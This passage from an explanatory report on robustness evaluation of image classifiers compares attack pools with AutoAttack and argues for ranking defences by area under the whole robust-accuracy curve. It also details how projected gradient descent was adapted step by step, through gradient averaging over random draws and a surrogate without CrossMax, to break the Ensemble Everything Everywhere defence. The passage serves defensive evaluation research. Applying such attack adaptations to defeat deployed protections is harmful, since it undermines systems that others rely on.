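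On the 13 test networks, the 12,000-query combinations had average optimality scores of 98.9% in l1 and 99.6% in both l2 and l-infinity. Tripling the budget from 4,000 queries added only 1.1 points in l1, 0.7 in l2 and 0.3 in l-infinity. In l1, restarts used 9,300 of the 12,000 queries. They evidently helped shorten some perturbations a little, but the gain from more restarts would also be small if the nearest errors had narrow basins that no restart reached.

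AutoAttack, the usual standard for such evaluations, tests a single perturbation size per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes and joined the results with straight lines to compare whole curves. The table gives the number of networks, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual size | Average robust accuracy at that size, compared with AutoAttack |
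|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. In l2, the largest difference was on an ImageNet network where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination, so AutoAttack had missed errors on at least 48 of the 1,000 images. On another ImageNet network, AutoAttack found l-infinity errors on at least nine images where the combination had found none, so a score near 100% did not mean that the combination had found every error within the perturbation limit.

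Rankings of defences depend heavily on the chosen perturbation size. Varying it for l2 on CIFAR-10 moved 17 of the 20 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. On ImageNet in l-infinity, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, so the ranking does not depend on one chosen size. They divide this area by the area for an ideal defence that matches the most robust network on each image. The resulting score can reverse a comparison made at a single size. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against l-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at an l2 size of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms at once. Over the whole curve, the network trained against three norms scored slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

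Comparing networks by area is still a choice, because the area weights every perturbation size up to the largest equally. A defender who expects only small perturbations could reasonably prefer the first network.

### When every attack misses the same errors

In the two-piece example, a pool of attacks that all start at the origin and follow the gradient would find an error at distance 3. The frontier would be 3 and every attack would have an optimality score of 100%, although the nearest error is at distance 1. Adding more attacks of the same kind would not change the result, because the score compares each attack only with the best one in the pool and doesn't account for errors that they all miss.

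Gradient search fell short against a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The defence adds random noise to copies of the picture at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. One of AutoAttack's four attacks is a random search that uses no gradients, but it did not make up for the failure of the other three.

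Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, mostly caused by the random noise. They then adapted projected gradient descent to the defence step by step, testing each version on 100 images:

| Attack | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Same, with perturbations computed on a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
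| Same, with gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| Same, with more draws, adjusted steps and another loss | 11.3% |
| Best result from this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% |

For about half the images, all four attacks in AutoAttack missed an error within the limit. The changes all used existing techniques, but each depended on knowing how the defence worked. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

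Even without knowing the true minimum, one can test whether an attack misses nearby errors. Zhang and colleagues used a method that replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every test input is certain to have an error nearby. A sound attack should then succeed almost every time, but the attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of inputs. If an attack fails this test, its results on the original network cannot be trusted, though an attack that passes may still miss the nearest error there.

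Mistakes can also make a defence look too weak. A bug in an early version of Zhang and colleagues' own evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Such a mistake is easy to detect, because anyone can measure a finished perturbation and run the network on the altered picture. They now save the pictures and check them with a separate program, but there is no comparable check for network errors that every attack has missed.

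This asymmetry also affects comparisons between defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so it will stay below the established defence's measured curve. But the established defence's true curve may lie far below its measured one. Proving that the established defence is more robust would require a lower bound on its distances as well as an attack on the new defence.
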